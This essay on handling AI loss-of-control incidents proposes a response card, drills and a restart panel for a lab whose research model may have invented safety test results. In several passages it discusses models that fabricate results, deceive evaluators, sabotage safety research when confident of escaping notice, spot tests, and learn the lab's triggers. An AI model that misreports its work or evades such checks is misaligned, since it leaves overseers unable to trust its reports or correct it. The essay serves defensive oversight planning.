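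*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a framework from the Transformative Futures Institute, matches the response to the kind of incident. If control fails by accident, for example because many systems interact too fast for people to follow, the framework recommends a circuit-breaker, an automatic interruption that is prepared beforehand and quick to reset, like a halt in stock trading. If a system is deliberately resisting control, the framework recommends that officials escalate in authorised steps and keep the measures in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

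The distinction between an accident and an adversary helps a lab decide when to resume, because an accident may end once the systems stop, while an adversary may wait for people to relax. It is less useful in the first hour, when staff can't tell which they are facing, and the framework doesn't cover detection or verification. A lab can work around this by using the circuit-breaker in every case, then applying the stricter conditions for resuming until it knows the cause.

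Even good plans may clash if every organisation writes its own. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that a public authority run a registry and publish a set of crisis scenarios. Labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and participants would hold regular tabletop exercises.

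Mengesha cites experiments in which players contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe. Cooperation collapses when players don't know exactly where the danger point is, even among those who want it to succeed. The registry might help labs that would pause if they expected others to do the same. But it would reveal what other labs intend, not where the danger point is, so the experiments support it only indirectly.

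Nobody seems to have tried these proposals in a real emergency. Most concern large public crises, but Wasil and colleagues imagine one that begins more quietly. In their scenario, a model does much of a company's research and suggests ways to make itself more secure, and evaluators doubt they could tell if it were lying.

### A card for one case

In a hypothetical case, a lab uses a model to run most of its safety experiments and write up the results. A researcher reads that a new safeguard passed 40 tests, but finds records of only 31. The lab plans to rely on the safeguard in a training run that starts on Monday. Nobody knows whether the other nine records were lost or the model made the tests up. The second possibility is realistic, since R&D World reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 acknowledges cases of the model "fabricating research results".

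The lab's one-page card might read as follows.

| Part | Doubtful results from the research model |
|---|---|
| Use this card if | A result that the model reported does not match the records, or the records are missing, and the result bears on safety. You do not need to know why. |
| First actions | (1) Phone the duty safety officer. Do not ask the model to explain first. (2) Suspend the model's research and any training run that relies on it. (3) Withdraw the permissions on the model's list. (4) Copy the records to the security team's archive. (5) Phone the heads of safety, security and training, and the outside reviewer. |
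| Who decides | The duty officer orders the first actions alone. Only the restart panel can reverse them. The panel is the head of safety, a researcher from another project and the outside reviewer. |
| Time limit | The work stops within 30 minutes of the first call. If the officer does not answer within 5 minutes, phone the deputy. The panel meets within 24 hours, then at least weekly. If it does not decide, the pause continues. |
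| Evidence needed to resume | People have rerun every result that supported a safety decision, and a random sample of the others. They have found the cause and can reproduce it. Neither the model nor any system trained on its work has supplied or checked this evidence. |
| If the cause stays unknown | The model may return only to work that people can check in full. |
| If the card does not fit | Say aloud what does not fit. Phone the head of safety. Protect, in this order, systems outside the lab, the records, and the next training run. |

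The card's entry condition is a symptom the researcher can observe, because a card headed "The model has deceived us" would be useless to someone who can't yet establish deception. The researcher will want to ask the model what happened, but a plausible answer might lead them to drop the matter before anyone else has heard of it. The panel can question the model later, when the records are safe.

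An officer can stop the work, but a panel decides when to restart it. The officer has to act quickly and may be wrong, while the panel has more time and should not be influenced by the schedule. The head of training is not on the panel because a restart helps that person meet a deadline.

The random sample has to be fairly large. If the model misreported 2% of its results and people reran 50 of them, the chance of finding no false report would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. They would have to rerun 149 to bring that chance below 5%. Even when a rerun gives the reported number, the experiment may be a poor test of the question.

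The evidence on the card is only a minimum, so the panel still has to judge whether the model is safe to use. The last option before the misfit instructions, a return to limited work, has a precedent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and then restored limited access. OpenAI designed those tests and judged the results itself, so the outside reviewer on the card would add some independence.

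The card might not fit if the model also helped guard the lab's networks, because suspending it could expose them. The ranked priorities are for such cases, as the critical safety functions are in a reactor control room. The officer might have people take over guarding the networks before suspending the model, even if that takes longer than 30 minutes.

### A drill to test the card

The drill should come without warning. Two organisers could slip a report with a mismatch into a researcher's ordinary work on a date only they know. A small real training run should depend on the report, so that the officer has to stop something. The organisers then record when somebody notices the mismatch, when the officer is called and when the run stops. They also record how long people argue about the cause before acting, which was the problem in the European exercises.

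The lab should use several versions of the drill, and staff should not be able to tell at the start which one they are in.

| What the organisers have arranged | A good response |
|---|---|
| The model invented nine tests | Use the card, and do not restore the model's full role |
| A storage fault deleted nine records | Use the card, find the fault and resume soon |
| Three models share a faulty reporting tool | Notice that the card covers only one model, and widen the pause |
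| The report and the records agree | Carry on working |

The version with the storage fault tests whether the lab can restart as well as stop. The version with three models tests whether people keep following a card that no longer fits the situation. The version with no mismatch shows how often staff raise false alarms.

The restart panel needs a separate exercise. It could follow the RAND format, which takes two hours, requires no preparation and changes the facts halfway through. In the first half, the panel would see the records and decide what more it needed. In the second, a colleague playing the model would offer a convincing explanation, and a manager would announce that a rival was about to release a product. The organisers would know what had happened, so they could score the panel's decision as well as its use of the card. Afterwards, the panel should review its first judgement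 and say which evidence it gave too much weight.

The lab could test whether the card itself helps by giving it to half the teams at random and giving the rest only the duty officer's phone number. One lab would need a long time to learn much. If it held a drill every quarter for two years and passed all eight, its true failure rate could still be around 31%, because a team that fails that often has about a 5% chance of passing eight drills in a row. Several labs could pool their results, perhaps through a registry like Mengesha's.

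### Where the comparison with cockpits and control rooms fails

Airline smoke checklists improved after investigators worked out what happened on Swissair 111. AI developers have very few incidents to learn from, and researchers can't trace any disaster to a model that misreported safety research. Mengesha points out that other industries built their safety systems over decades of practice, and that AI may be too dangerous to learn about in the same way. The numbers on the card are therefore guesses, and nobody has data showing that 30 minutes is better than three hours.

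Labs don't have a validated simulator either. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026) put four models from 2025 into an imitation AI lab and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. They found no sabotage, but warned that they might not catch a model that sabotaged research only when it was very confident of escaping notice. When asked, two of the models could tell these tests from ordinary use. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence for restarting a suspect model than a successful test flight is for returning an aircraft to service.

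A model may also have read the plan. If the card is in the lab's shared documents or on its website, the model could learn which mismatches lead to a pause. Keeping the card secret would prevent this, but then outsiders could not hold the lab to it. Random checks are a partial solution because even if the model learns that people will rerun a tenth of its results, it can't tell which tenth.

A model that supplies the evidence about itself is harder to deal with. The radiation monitors at Palo Verde misled the operators, but they had no aims of their own. The enemy team in Millennium Challenge is a closer comparison, because it avoided the radio links that its opponents expected to intercept. The card tries to solve this by excluding evidence that comes from the model or from systems trained on its work. If the model did most of the research, checking without that evidence may be very slow,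 and the lab may have few people left who can repeat the research. A lab that wants the option of checking has to keep those people in practice.

A lab that pauses its main research model for two months may fall behind competitors that carry on, whereas an airline loses little to its rivals when one crew lands early. This competitive pressure hardly affects the first actions, which may set the lab back a day or a week. It matters more for the restart, when every further week makes weak evidence look more acceptable. Mengesha suggests that organisations could post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act on their own triggers. That would make it more expensive to ignore a trigger, but it would not compensate a lab for the time it lost by acting on one.

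False alarms may be a bigger problem here than in a control room, because they are likely to be common. Suppose that one in 100 of the model's projects contains a false report, and that the card flags 80% of those but also 5% of honest projects. In 1,000 projects it would raise 8 real alarms and about 50 false ones, so about 14% of its alarms would be real. By the rule C / (C + L), a pause is still worthwhile if missing a false report would do more than about six times as much harm as a needless pause. That is probably true for a result that a safeguard depends on but not for a minor chart, so the card applies only to results that bear on safety.

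A lab that paused its research for 50 false alarms might still abandon the card. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a rule's credibility and create pressure to relax it. Better record-keeping would help, since lost files would probably cause many of the mismatches that trigger false alarms.

### Whether prepared rules are too crude or too easy to change

The card treats nine lost files and nine invented tests in the same way. In both cases it stops safety research, which may be the work the lab most needs. It also misses a model whose records agree with its reports but whose conclusions are wrong. Models change so quickly that the card may be out of date within months.

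Crude rules do less harm in the first actions than they would in the restart decision, because people take over within a day. For restarting, the card therefore sets only minimum conditions and leaves the rest to judgement. The card won't help staff detect false conclusions when the records are tidy, so the lab has to look for those by checking research that nobody has reason to doubt. Frequent model changes are a good reason to keep the card short and have it describe symptoms. A mismatch between a report and its records, for example, will mean much the same with next year's model.

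The other objection is that a company will revise the rule when it becomes inconvenient. Mengesha notes that managers resist written triggers because these limit their freedom and expose the trade-offs they make. Developers have already rewritten their safety frameworks, sometimes for good reasons. A ban on revision would leave labs with bad rules, but labs can make it harder to weaken a rule quietly. A lab could deposit each dated version with an outside body and publish its reasons for any change. It could also let stricter rules take effect at once, but delay weaker ones for 60 days and never apply them to a pause already under way.

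A determined company could still ignore all this. Mengesha concedes that no scheme can guarantee compliance without enforcement, but argues that an imperfect scheme now is better than a perfect one later, particularly when institutions still have to learn. This argument is convincing for phone lists, permission lists and drills, which cost little and improve with use, but less so for a registry of filed plans. Mengesha admits that a registry could create false confidence if organisations treat filing as preparation. Alyeska had a plan on file and was still unprepared. The body that holds the plans could reduce this risk by asking each lab for the date and results of its last drill, including any failures.
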